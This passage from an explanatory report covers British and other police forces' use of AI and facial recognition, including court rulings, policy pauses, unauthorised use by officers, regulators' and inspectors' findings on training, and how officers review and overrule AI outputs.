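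*Bridges* also shows the limits of checking for paperwork. South Wales Police had carried out a data protection impact assessment, as the law required, but the judges found it deficient because it was based on the mistaken assumption that the cameras did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. An officer who looked for the assessment would have found it, and could hardly have been expected to spot the error.

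### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

The Metropolitan Police rewrote its policy on live facial recognition in September 2024. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the new policy in the High Court, arguing that officers still had too much say over where, why and against whom they used the cameras. The court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

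Under the policy, as described in the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of The Metropolis* (2026), a deployment must meet six conditions:

- It falls within one of three permitted "use cases".
- The people on the watchlist belong to permitted categories.
- Their images meet the rules on watchlist images.
- The location is a permitted one.
- An authorising officer has decided that the deployment is proportionate.
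- The force has met its transparency requirements, which include signs at the site and notices online.

The first use case covers hotspots, meaning small areas where crime is high or rising or where missing people are likely to be. The second covers protecting critical infrastructure, and public events for which there is intelligence of a threat. The Met relied on this use case at the Notting Hill Carnival and at Heathrow Airport in 2025. The third requires specific intelligence that someone eligible for a watchlist is likely to be at a particular place.

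The use case affects who can be on the watchlist. For a crime hotspot, the applicant lists the main types of offence in the area on LFR Form 1, and the authorising officer approves them. Suppose the form lists violence and weapons offences. A man the local command suspects of shoplifting can't be added to the watchlist on that ground, because the form doesn't list theft. He can be added if he is wanted by the courts, whatever the offence. A missing teenager can be added only if there is specific intelligence that she is likely to be in the area. An officer checking whether someone belongs on the day's watchlist would start with the form.

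Thompson and Carlo had a point about how much of London the policy covers. An area counts as a crime hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command. So between a quarter and a half of the small areas in every command could qualify, even in the quietest parts of the city. But a broad power can still be lawful if clear rules govern its use. The judges were deciding whether the policy had such rules, not whether it was too broad, and they found that it did. The rules guard against what Lord Bingham, in an earlier case quoted in the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), called "whim, caprice, malice or predilection".

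The most doubtful part of the definition lets the Met use "operational experience" alongside crime data, or instead of it, to identify a hotspot. The claimants said this was too vague. The judges read it as the organisation's accumulated experience, not an individual officer's hunch, so an officer who proposes a site because it "feels right" is outside the policy as the judges understood it. They also had evidence from a Met witness that the force divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner, and scores each one on the number of crimes, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they occurred.

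The court did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate or breached the duty to consider equality, because the claimants did not argue either point. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The ruling also concerns only one force's policy, and another force can't rely on it without having comparable rules. Big Brother Watch was raising money for an appeal, according to its page *Facial recognition fight*.

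The judges also did not rule on how police had treated Thompson, who was stopped under the previous policy. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. Even if a deployment meets all six conditions, the cameras can misidentify someone.

### When permission is withdrawn

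Officers may need to check again whether a use is authorised, even if they checked a few months earlier. In June 2026, Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, disclosed that he had told some forces to stop using AI to turn records of interviews into statements for court. Rzeczpospolita's *Brytyjski wymiar sprawiedliwości zmaga się z nowym problemem. Chodzi o AI* reported that he had similar concerns about using it to draw up the schedules of material that police must disclose to the defence.

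IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* reports that the forces had begun using commercial products before anyone had finished assessing them. Murray wanted AI in criminal justice to be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt", but he did not say how anyone would measure that. The phrase describes how sure a jury must be of a defendant's guilt and does not translate into an error rate for software.

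Reports differ on whether the pause was an order or a request, and on how many forces it covered. IBTimes UK described an order to forces across England and Wales, but Murray spoke of "some" forces, and Irish Legal News' *England* reported that he had asked them to pause while PoliceAI developed safeguards. Chief officers still make operational decisions, so officers who read about the pause in the news would still have had to find out what their own chief had decided. Nothing changed in Kent, because the force had already banned AI-written statements in January.

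A pause on one product also does not settle whether officers may use later ones. PoliceAI is developing its own tools to prepare and check case files. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, writes in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) that pilots were due to start in 2026 and a national rollout in 2027. If forces approve those tools, that approval will not cover the commercial products that Murray stopped.

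In 2026 Patrick Griffin, the chief prosecutor of the US state of Connecticut, imposed a moratorium on using AI "to draft, author and/or narrate criminal reports", with the support of the State Police and the police chiefs' association. The software in question drafts a report from an officer's body-camera audio. Griffin objected that a police report also depends on what the officer saw, smelled and feared, and that officers would in effect be swearing to "what a computer believes it heard".

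Mahony's *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* also reports the case for the software. Captain Ryan Maynard of the State Police said that Draft One, made by Axon, works only from the recording and so does not fill gaps with invented material. That is an advantage over a general chatbot, but the recording can itself mislead. Most errors of this kind will be less obvious than one in Utah, where a body camera picked up a Disney film playing in the background and the resulting report stated that an officer had turned into a frog.

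The State Police's ten-year, $120 million contract with Axon included an option to buy Draft One. New Haven's police had already bought it and were testing it on low-priority calls that did not lead to an arrest. Neither the option nor the purchase gave officers permission to use the software for criminal reports after Griffin's moratorium. It is less clear whether the moratorium covered New Haven's test, because a report on a minor call with no arrest may not count as a "criminal report". An officer there would have needed to ask the department or the prosecutor.

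Permission can change quickly, so an officer should read the current version of a policy, not a saved copy. Kent, for example, plans to review its Copilot procedure every three months. Even a recently dated policy can contain outdated information. The Surrey and Sussex policy is dated February 2026, but one of its examples of a language model is Google Bard, a name Google dropped two years earlier.

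### Use without permission

A few police employees in Sweden used an app called Clearview AI in operational work between autumn 2019 and March 2020 without prior authorisation, according to *Swedish DPA Fines Police for their Use of Clearview AI's Facial Recognition*. The app compares a photograph of a face with a vast collection of images taken from the web. Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened an investigation after reading about the police's use of the app in the news.

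In *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*, IMY held the Police Authority responsible rather than its employees. The regulator found that the force had processed biometric data unlawfully, had not carried out an impact assessment, and had not done enough as an organisation to make sure its staff followed the law. In February 2021 it fined the force 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000. It also ordered the force to train its employees, to tell people, where secrecy rules allowed, that their data had gone to Clearview, and to have the data erased as far as possible. None of the five layers was in place, but employees could open the app, it worked, and apparently no one had stopped them.

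In Britain, attention has turned to individual officers. Two investigations in Derbyshire concern different people, and the claims in both are still allegations.

The first is a criminal investigation, announced by the force in June 2026, into whether an officer perverted the course of justice by using AI to create evidential material in several cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the force had removed the officer from frontline duties and that the CPS was in contact with defence teams and the courts. According to Irish Legal News, the detective allegedly asked a chatbot to make victims' statements as powerful as possible and to write case summaries that would encourage prosecutors to bring charges. The authorities are reviewing several rape convictions. Prosecutors had brought no charges by late August,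 and no arrest or charge had been made public by early December.

If those allegations are true, the detective's offence would not depend on the details of AI policy, because shaping a victim's words to get a result is wrong whatever tool is used.

The second investigation more directly concerns the limits of permission. Derbyshire referred another detective to the IOPC on 23 June, and the IOPC began investigating possible gross misconduct in August, according to LBC's *Police watchdog investigating detective over 'inappropriate' use of AI* (2026). The detective is alleged to have used AI to create policy decisions, manage risk and justify decisions, and to have entered sensitive case data. HuffPost Greece's *Βρετανία*, citing the Financial Times, described the officer as a detective chief inspector who had allegedly used AI for decision logs, in which investigators record their reasons at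 each stage of a case.

Here, the force had authorised Copilot for drafting reports and summarising information, and the IOPC is examining whether the officer broke the conditions of use. Read literally, those conditions barred nearly all the material detectives would use for these tasks, because most of their reports are about cases and most of the information they might want to summarise is operational or personal. That would not excuse an officer who ignored a clear prohibition, but busy people are likely to misread a rule like this.

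In October 2026 the IOPC's director general, Rachel Watson, wrote to the National Police Chiefs' Council after several forces had referred officers for using AI outside policy. She was concerned that officers who believe they are doing the right thing, perhaps by speeding up a process, could face investigation and even dismissal because they do not know what is allowed. The IOPC (2026) wants forces to have clear policies, update them often, explain them regularly and design them around the work officers actually do. Watson also told the Financial Times that misuse could inadvertently cause trials to collapse (Luck, *Police officers at risk of accidentally committing misconduct by using AI inappropriately*).

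Watson seems less confident than Murray about forces' existing policies. Murray said in June that every force had a good policy on Copilot. Four months later, Watson said it would be concerning if some forces still had no AI policy at all. Both may be right, since a force can have sensible rules for Copilot and none for anything else. However, even a good policy would not prevent the cases Watson described if officers had not read it.

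It is hard to say how common unauthorised use is. The IOPC had two independent investigations under way in October and knew of others that forces were handling themselves. Dorset Police searched its records from January 2023 to May 2026 and found no disciplinary proceedings for misusing AI. This could mean that officers there follow the rules, or that breaches have gone undetected.

### Do strict rules push officers towards unapproved tools?

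An officer who has to complete an impact assessment and wait for a signature may find it easier to open ChatGPT on a phone. The force then loses control of the data and has no record of the use, which is worse than approving an imperfect tool. In *Shadow AI risks in policing*, Coleman, a Chicago police officer who has interviewed police leaders in nine states, argues that officers turn to public chatbots because they have too much paperwork and outdated systems, not because they want to break rules.

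This is plausible, but there is little evidence that strictness is the cause. Coleman writes that officers "may be" using such tools and gives no figures. In Sweden, IMY criticised the police for having too little control over their staff. The second Derbyshire detective allegedly broke the conditions on a tool that the force had provided, so supplying an approved product may not be enough.

Coleman argues for deciding which AI applications are acceptable, providing them centrally and telling officers what they may do with them, rather than banning or ignoring AI. Kent has done some of this. Every member of staff has a version of Copilot, and eight of the ten examples in the force's table are permitted. An officer can check in a minute whether a common task is allowed, without asking for a signature. Strict rules are easier to follow when they are specific and officers have a lawful way to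 do most of their work.

Kent's two prohibitions cover witness statements and case papers, the paperwork officers would most like to hand over to AI. The national tools for case files will not reach every force until 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a force could run a supervised trial on less serious work, as New Haven did with calls that involved no arrest. Mistakes in this work do less harm, but they are harder to find because no defence lawyer will check the report for them.

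## What training an officer needs

Police forces use "training" to mean at least four things: general awareness of AI, instruction in a specific product, instruction in the law, and tested competence. An officer can have one without the others. A detective who has finished the force's online AI course may know that algorithms can be biased but not whether she can arrest someone because of a face match.

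General awareness training should teach officers to recognise when a product uses AI, to expect it to make mistakes, and to know whom to ask before using it. These courses mostly teach principles such as fairness, privacy and human oversight. That is enough for staff who neither use an AI system nor act on its output.

Training on a specific product should teach an operator to use it properly. For a face search, the operator needs to know how to choose and crop the image, how to find out which threshold applies, and how to read a similarity score without mistaking it for a probability. For Copilot, training includes learning which files the chatbot can access. Product knowledge goes out of date fastest because suppliers keep changing their products.

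Legal instruction covers what officers may do with an AI system's output. For example, an investigator should know that a face match is intelligence, not evidence, and needs corroboration. A detective who uses a chatbot to make a timeline should know that she has to keep the timeline.

The other three are courses, whereas tested competence is a result, which some officers would achieve without taking a course and others would not achieve even after several. A trainer could give an operator 30 candidate lists with known answers, including some that do not contain the right person, and count the mistakes. For a detective who uses a chatbot, the trainer could remove a fact from a case summary and see whether the detective notices.

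### What the law requires

Article 4 of the AI Act is the only EU training duty already in force, and it is the weakest. It has been softened to a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which a police force could probably meet with an awareness course.

Article 26(2) is stricter and requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Because the article lists competence separately from training, a certificate of attendance should not be enough, although the article does not prescribe a test. For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from a CCTV still, Article 14 also requires two people with those qualities to each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police from this two-person check if it treats the check as disproportionate. Forces do not have to meet either requirement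 until December 2027.

British law is vaguer. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires forces to take organisational measures to comply with it and to be able to demonstrate that they do. It also makes training the staff who process personal data one of the tasks of a force's data protection officer. It does not require officers to pass a course before they use an AI system.

According to the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, all users of the Police National Database receive training from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. But this training comes with access to the database, so an investigator who asks a colleague to run a search may never receive it.

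Washington State's facial recognition law, passed in 2020, requires government agencies to periodically train everyone who operates a facial recognition service or processes personal data obtained from one. The training must cover what the service can and cannot do and how to interpret and act on its output. Where a decision could have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, the training must also cover the human review that the law requires. A detective who receives a name from a face search is processing personal data obtained from the service, so on a natural reading she must be trained too. The law does not specify how often training must take place or set a pass mark.

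### What inspectors found in 2026

The best recent account of what British investigators know about face matches is a report by His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales. In November 2025, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned the inspectorate to review retrospective facial recognition, and it published the report a year later.

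In March and April 2026, inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces: the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors found experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a facial recognition match and the need to corroborate it. Less experienced investigators often understood less, and some did not know that a match was intelligence and needed further enquiries.

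Some investigators acted on this misunderstanding. Inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a possible match before taking action, and that in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the technology that they took inappropriate investigative action. The inspectorate could not say for certain whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

We can't tell from words like "some" and "a small number" how common the problem is, and seven forces are a small part of British policing. But Biometric Update reported that less experienced investigators are more likely to request face searches, which makes the problem more worrying because they are also the least likely to know how far to trust a match.

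The inspectorate found that guidance and training existed mostly for the operators who search the Police National Database. Some forces had no local policy and relied on limited national guidance. Experienced investigators still did better, perhaps because they apply to face matches what they have learned from years of anonymous tips and mistaken witnesses. A new detective lacks that experience and needs somebody to explain the rule.

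HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* groups the report's 16 recommendations under five aims: better national and local governance, clear national standards, more consistent use, clear oversight and supervision, and better guidance and training, especially for investigators. These are the main actions and their deadlines:

| Who should act | What they should do | Deadline |
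|---|---|---|
| College of Policing | Review training and professional development for database users, and make sure national training for investigators includes guidance on face searches | June 2027 |
| All forces | Have a policy on retrospective facial recognition | Mid-2027 |
| National Police Chiefs' Council | Set rules for communicating with the public | June 2027 |
| Home Office | Consider new legislation and require a statutory code of practice | June 2027 |
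| Officials | Carry out more data protection impact assessments and review the audit requirements | June 2027 |
| National Police Chiefs' Council | Decide what information forces must collect about their searches | End of 2027 |
| Government | Set up independent oversight of all police facial recognition | End of 2027 |
| Home Office | Introduce the national facial recognition system, with robust and mandatory training in place | End of 2027 |

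Police request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, and at that rate they will request well over 300,000 more before the deadline for mandatory training. Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, told LBC that work was already under way in the areas the recommendations highlight, including helping chief constables strengthen training.

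Forces can correct the most dangerous misunderstanding, treating a match as more than a lead, without waiting for a national course. An operator could state at the top of every result that a match is a lead and must be corroborated before anyone acts on it. Every investigator who receives a result would then have been told the rule, though they would still need training in what counts as good corroboration.

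### A survey of people who had been trained

The Home Office published a survey of police users of the Police National Database at the same time as the inspectorate's report. These users should all have had the College's training, so the results are not good evidence about untrained detectives.

Biometric Update reports that 779 people responded to the survey, or 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds of respondents could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third were wrong or unsure about this.

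The response rate was 13%, so these shares may not hold for all users. The survey may understate the problem if people interested in the subject were more likely to respond, or overstate it if people with complaints about their training were. But even if everyone who didn't respond knew the right answer, about 260 people with access to the database did not.

The finding on recent training also needs some care, because someone who cannot recall a course in the past year may have taken a good one two years ago or forgotten one from last spring. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* notes that training and guidance for users were reissued after the laboratory found bias in the algorithm. A force can show that it sent out such material, but that is weak evidence that anyone read it.

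The answers about evidence are more troubling than those about recent training, because the rule on evidence is central to the use of face searches. If a third of the trained users who responded did not reliably know it, access to the database is a poor guide to competence. The survey does not show what share of the investigators who only receive matches know the rule, but they are unlikely to do better.

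### The trained operator and the untrained recipient

A trained operator usually passes a face match to an officer who may have no training in the technology. According to the Home Office's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, an officer who wants to identify a person in an image sends it to someone trained to use the technology. The operator then verifies the match and passes it to the investigating officers, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

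The word "verifies" can mislead an investigator who is told that a colleague has verified a match. The operator has compared two faces and decided that they look alike, but the investigator may think the police have confirmed the suspect's identity. The investigator may then assume that the trained operator has already dealt with any doubt, while the operator expects the investigator to look for corroboration.

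People other than the operator then rely on the match. An investigator may ask a different team to make the arrest. Officers from one force arrested Alvi Choudhury, for example, after another force ran the search. A custody sergeant then decides whether to authorise detention, based largely on what the arresting officer says. Possibly nobody after the operator has had any training in facial recognition.

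Recipients therefore need more than the general awareness CENTRIC suggests for staff who do not use AI. They need to know what the operator checked and what remains for them to check, but not how to operate the system. They should be able to ask for and understand the original image, the score and the other candidates. This training would take much less time than an operator's course, and the inspectorate's findings suggest that less experienced investigators should have it first.

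A force can also build some of the instruction into its software. The inspectorate singled out West Yorkshire Police's FaceReveal as effective for managing and analysing face searches. A system of that kind could show the standard warning with the image whenever an investigator opens a result, so that officers see it when they need it. People stop noticing warnings they see every day, so this should supplement training rather than replace it.

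### What the Information Commissioner's audits found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has looked at training as a data protection issue. The ICO (2025) began auditing forces that had adopted facial recognition early, first South Wales and Gwent, then Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. It counts these as five forces, apparently because it audited South Wales and Gwent together.

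The forces had agreed to the audits. Auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff, inspected records and watched demonstrations of the technology. In August 2026 the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reported 107 recommendations. The forces accepted 93 in full and 14 in part, according to Biometric Update. Areas that needed urgent attention included senior oversight, training, and staff's understanding of their roles and responsibilities.

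The ICO found that forces generally had a documented lawful basis for using facial recognition, and that they tended to comply better when using live systems than when searching stored images. This fits with what the inspectorate found. A live deployment has a van, a watchlist and an officer in charge, so a force can see whom it needs to train. Retrospective searches are part of ordinary detective work and involve many more people.

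Greater Manchester Police had the weakest result. The ICO gave it only "limited" assurance for retrospective searches, because it had no policy on using the Police National Database for them and had not defined people's roles. A force cannot plan its training properly until it has decided who runs searches, who checks the results and who acts on them.

In Leicestershire, the ICO recommended appropriate technical training for data protection and privacy staff, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*. Data protection officers need this training because the law makes them responsible for training others, and they can't explain the risks of a face search without understanding how one works.

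The ICO published its audit of the Metropolitan Police later in 2026, after the other five. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the ICO made 11 recommendations on live facial recognition and 18 on retrospective searches, including all three marked urgent. The ICO also found that the data protection officer appeared "detached" from the oversight and management of retrospective searches.

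The Met's training problems were with live facial recognition. The force was not refreshing this training and did not officially record how many people had completed it. An officer who trained before the force rewrote its policy in September 2024 and has had no refresher would have learned only the old rules, unless somebody briefed them separately.

Without official completion figures, the force would also struggle to show that everyone working on a deployment had been trained, though they may well have been. A member of the public who challenges a stop, or a court that hears the case, should not have to rely on a supervisor's memory of who was trained.

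The ICO still rated the Met's data protection assurance as "reasonable" for both technologies, meaning that suitable procedures were in place but needed improvement. The audits assessed how the organisation manages personal data and did not measure how accurately staff compare faces, so a force could earn the highest rating even if its operators often chose the wrong person.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes research in which 35% of people named proper officer training as a top factor in regulating police facial recognition. Accuracy came first, at 53%. Training can affect accuracy too, because the accuracy of a face search depends partly on the person who reads the results.

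### Do face-comparison courses work?

In a retrospective search, a person has to choose from the software's candidates, a point stressed in evidence submitted to the UK Parliament after a workshop at the University of New South Wales in Sydney. Psychologists have tested how well people make this choice.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, studied a system that screens passport applications for fraud. In their first experiment, people without special training compared a face with a list of candidates that the software had picked from a large database of passport photographs. They made errors on more than half of the lists for adults' faces and more than 60% for children's.

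The second experiment compared students with passport officers who had been trained on the system and used it in their daily work. The officers did no better than the students. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, scored 20 percentage points higher than both groups.

The task is hard because the wrong candidates are lookalikes. Everyday experience of recognising people helps little, since most of it is with faces we already know. Passport photographs are much better than most CCTV stills, but a detective can use other information about a suspect, which the participants did not have.

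The examiners may have done better because of their training, but they may also have had more natural ability or learned from years of working beside skilled colleagues. The experiment compared existing groups, so it could not separate these explanations.

In *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) reviewed the content of 11 courses for police, security and intelligence staff. They evaluated four of these courses by having 152 novices and 236 specialist staff compare faces before and after training.

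Face-comparison courses lasting an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, yet 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course on facial examiners' methods produced a small improvement, but only on some tests. A force that relies on feedback forms would therefore learn almost nothing about whether its course works. Trainees who leave more confident but no more skilled may also be less willing to doubt a match.

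*Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021) reports more encouraging results than the earlier work. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues told novices to concentrate on the features that expert examiners find most useful: ears, and marks such as scars, freckles and blemishes. Six minutes of this training improved accuracy by 6%, about half of the experts' advantage. The earlier courses also taught people to compare features, but knowing which features to concentrate on may help more.

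Police may not see the same gain. A hood or long hair can hide the ears, and a blurred still may not show freckles. The result also comes from novices in an experiment, and an operator may perform differently months after the lesson, with a queue of searches to finish. But the lesson takes only six minutes, so a force could test whether it helps its own staff.

Practice with feedback may also help. In *Feedback Training for Facial Image Comparison*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) found that people improved when they were told after each comparison whether they had been right. The benefit carried over to new faces only among those who had scored poorly in an initial test, which is a good reason to test operators before training them. Ordinary police work is a poor substitute for this training because operators may never hear that a match was wrong. The inspectorate also found that forces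 often lacked the information to judge what their searches had contributed to investigations.

These experiments all measure how well people tell faces apart. It is much easier to teach people that a match needs corroboration. An investigator who is bad at comparing faces can still check whether a suspect was at work when the burglary took place. The poor results for short courses are therefore no reason to stop training recipients. It is even more important that recipients know to look for other evidence if operators keep making mistakes after training.

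The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council told the ICO that their measures against the algorithm's bias included staff training, but the results weaken that defence of the current system. Training can teach operators that false matches are more common for Black women, which may make them more cautious. But it may not make them better at telling two similar women apart, which they must do to catch a false match. Replacing the algorithm, as the Home Office plans to do, is a more reliable remedy.

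### What a training record should show

An officer who asks "am I trained to use this?" should be able to find the answer in a record, and so should a supervisor. The record needs five things: what the training covered, how the officer did in a test, when they took it, when it expires, and whether access to the system depends on it. These invented entries for a face-search operator show the difference between a weak record and a useful one:

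| | Weak entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "AI training" | Image choice, threshold and similarity scores for the current search software; legal status of a match |
| Test | "Attended" | 26 of 30 candidate lists correct, one wrong person chosen; all legal questions correct |
| Date | "2024" | 3 March 2026 |
| Expiry | None | 3 March 2027, or sooner if the software or policy changes |
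| Access | Certificate in a personnel file | Search account closes when the training expires |

The test should record missed matches and wrong matches separately, because two operators with the same score can pose very different risks. Missing the right person may lose the police a lead, while picking the wrong person may send officers to the home of someone who has nothing to do with the case. The force should set the pass mark before it sees the results, or it may choose one that everybody has already met.

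Having training expire after a year is a reasonable default, but there is little evidence for any particular interval. A change in the system is a better reason to retrain. When Idemia's algorithm replaces Cognitec's, operators will have to learn what the new scores mean, even if they recently passed a test on the old software. Their legal training will still be valid unless the rules have changed too.

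If accounts close automatically when training lapses, the only operator on duty one night could be locked out during a search for a missing child. The force could allow a supervisor to reopen the account for that search and record why. If supervisors do this every week, the force has too few trained operators.

Officers who only receive results have no search account, so the force can't enforce their training by closing one. It could instead require investigators to pass a short test on what a match means before they can request a search. The request form could check automatically whether they have passed. An investigator who has not passed would have to take the test or ask a trained colleague to handle the result. The arresting officers and the custody sergeant never fill in the form, so the result they receive should still carry the warning.

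## How an officer overrules a recommendation

Officers overrule an AI system when they dismiss an alert, pass over a face on a list of candidates, change a risk score or delete a paragraph that a chatbot wrote. Under the College of Policing's *Appendix 2* (2025), they must follow force policy but use their professional judgement to decide when to follow or depart from the AI.

How much effort this takes depends on what happens if the officer does nothing.

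| Output | Who decides | Information and time | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition alert | The officer near the camera, with the operator's advice | Two pictures, the reason the person is on the watchlist, and the person in view; often seconds | The person walks on |
| Candidate from a face search | The operator, then the investigator | The photographs and scores, then the whole case file; usually hours or days | The name goes no further |
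| Risk score | Whoever takes the decision, such as a custody sergeant considering bail | The score, the person's record and what they or their lawyer say; minutes or hours | The score stays on the record and colleagues may rely on it |
| Draft text | The officer who will sign or use it | The recording, notes and the officer's own memory; usually until a deadline | The draft goes into the file, mistakes included |

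Officers who ignore a face match may lose a suspect, but they do not harm the person the software picked out. However, if they ignore a mistake in a risk score or a draft, they have in effect accepted it.

An officer may need to change a risk score because the system used wrong information or lacked information the officer has. Suppose software rates a detained man as a flight risk because his record shows he once failed to attend court. If the entry belongs to another man with the same name, the custody sergeant should get the record corrected and run the score again. Changing only the score would leave the mistake for the next officer. If the entry is right but the man was in hospital that day, the sergeant should overrule the score and write down why. Officers can raise a score as well as lower it, as when a Spanish officer raises the risk level the VioGén system has given a victim of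 domestic violence.

An officer can see and correct a false sentence in a draft, but to find an omission, the officer has to start from the recording or notes and check that each important point appears in the draft. If there are many mistakes, it is safer to discard the draft and start again, because an officer who edits it may keep its selection of details.

### The power to disregard an output

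Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can decide not to use it, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Those people must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Article 14 requires the supplier to build a system that people can overrule, and Article 26 requires the police force to assign the job of overruling it to someone with the authority to do so. If a force let only a superintendent reject a match, the constable comparing the two faces could object to the match but not reject it.

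Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification. Separate confirmation matters because someone who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match is not giving a fresh opinion. The Act's preamble allows the operator to be one of the two. EU or national law can exempt the police, so the rule could be weakest where a mistake can get someone detained.

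Article 14 will not bind police forces until December 2027, but a narrower rule in Article 5 already applies. Eurasia Review notes that this rule bars decisions with adverse legal effects if they are based solely on the output of an authorised live system.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement in the UK

British law restricts decisions in which no human played a meaningful part, but it does not give officers a specific power to overrule AI. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the law enforcement rules on such decisions, and the new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

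Under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended part of the Data Protection Act, a decision counts as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved in making it. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person it concerns. An arrest or a refusal of bail would qualify.

If a force takes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, it must tell the person and let them make representations, challenge the decision and have a human intervene. The Northern Irish business guide *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes an exemption for limited reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an inquiry. A force that uses this exemption must have someone meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A solely automated decision that uses sensitive data, such as facial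 measurements, needs the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises it.

Parliament left the word "meaningful" largely undefined. *Part 5 Data protection and privacy* of the 2025 Act requires anyone judging whether a human meaningfully reconsidered a decision to consider how far the conclusion came from profiling, the automated assessment of a person's characteristics or likely behaviour. The Secretary of State can make regulations on what does and does not count as meaningful.

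The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has not yet filled this gap for the police. Its law enforcement guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still describes the old rule and is under review. The ICO drafted new guidance on automated decisions in 2026, but its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* limits this to the general data protection regime and refers police forces to the older guidance. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*.

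The draft is still a useful guide, because both regimes depend on meaningful human involvement. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* reports that the regulator expects the reviewer to play an active part beyond occasional spot checks, to have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and to step in before the decision takes effect.

The Home Office says in *Police use of facial recognition* that the technology is not automated decision-making, because officers and trained operators always decide whether and how to use a match. That is true when they actually make that decision. But if a detective seeks an arrest based only on the system's top candidate, without looking for other evidence, the detective is doing little more than approving the system's result, and a court might not consider that meaningful human involvement.

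### From a live alert to release or arrest

The College of Policing's national guidance, *Live facial recognition*, leaves chief officers to set out in their own procedures what happens after an alert. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a pilot in one of the force's divisions, is one example.

Suppose a camera at a station matches a man in a cap to a custody photograph of someone wanted for missing a court date. The software shows both pictures to the operator and to an engagement officer, whose job is to respond to alerts. They also see why the wanted person is on the watchlist.

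They then compare the faces and consider what might have caused the software to make an error. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls this adjudication. Possible causes include the person's appearance or behaviour (such as a head covering or a downward glance), conditions such as glare or rain, and the algorithm itself. The operator can advise, but the engagement officer has the final say. This is sensible because the officer can see what a picture of a face does not show, such as the man's height and build.

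If the officers decide that the pictures show different people, nobody approaches the man, and the College counts this as a false alert. The officers could be wrong, but they will probably never find out, because nobody speaks to him. If they have let a wanted man go, their mistake will appear in the statistics as the software's.

If the officer thinks the match may be right, British Transport Police generally expect them to approach the man after assessing risks such as a weapon. The officer must say at the start that they are a police officer. They need no special legal power to ask questions. Refusal by the man to give his name is not in itself an offence and does not automatically justify an arrest.

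After an alert, the officer has to find out whether this is the man in the photograph and whether the police still have a reason to want him. If his documents contradict the alert, the officer needs a good reason to prefer the alert. An officer in Reno, Nevada, overlooked this and arrested a man whose identification contradicted a casino's face match.

British Transport Police tell officers that an alert alone cannot justify an arrest, a search or detention. Officers normally complete their checks before using their powers, but they may act first if the person will not cooperate and they genuinely believe it is necessary. They must then complete the checks as soon as possible. They still need reasonable grounds for suspicion, not just a sincere belief.

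Finally, the officer arrests the man or lets him go, and tells the operator what happened. The operator logs all alerts.

An officer may accept that an alert is correct and still have no reason to arrest anyone. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a deployment in Victoria where officers approached a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. Police later said the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not a warrant. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true and that they led to 962 arrests, so more than half of the true alerts did not lead to an arrest.

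The other ten alerts were false. According to the BBC, officers did not stop four of the people concerned. In each case, someone may have spotted the mistake from the pictures, or the person may have already gone.

### From a retrospective match to an investigation

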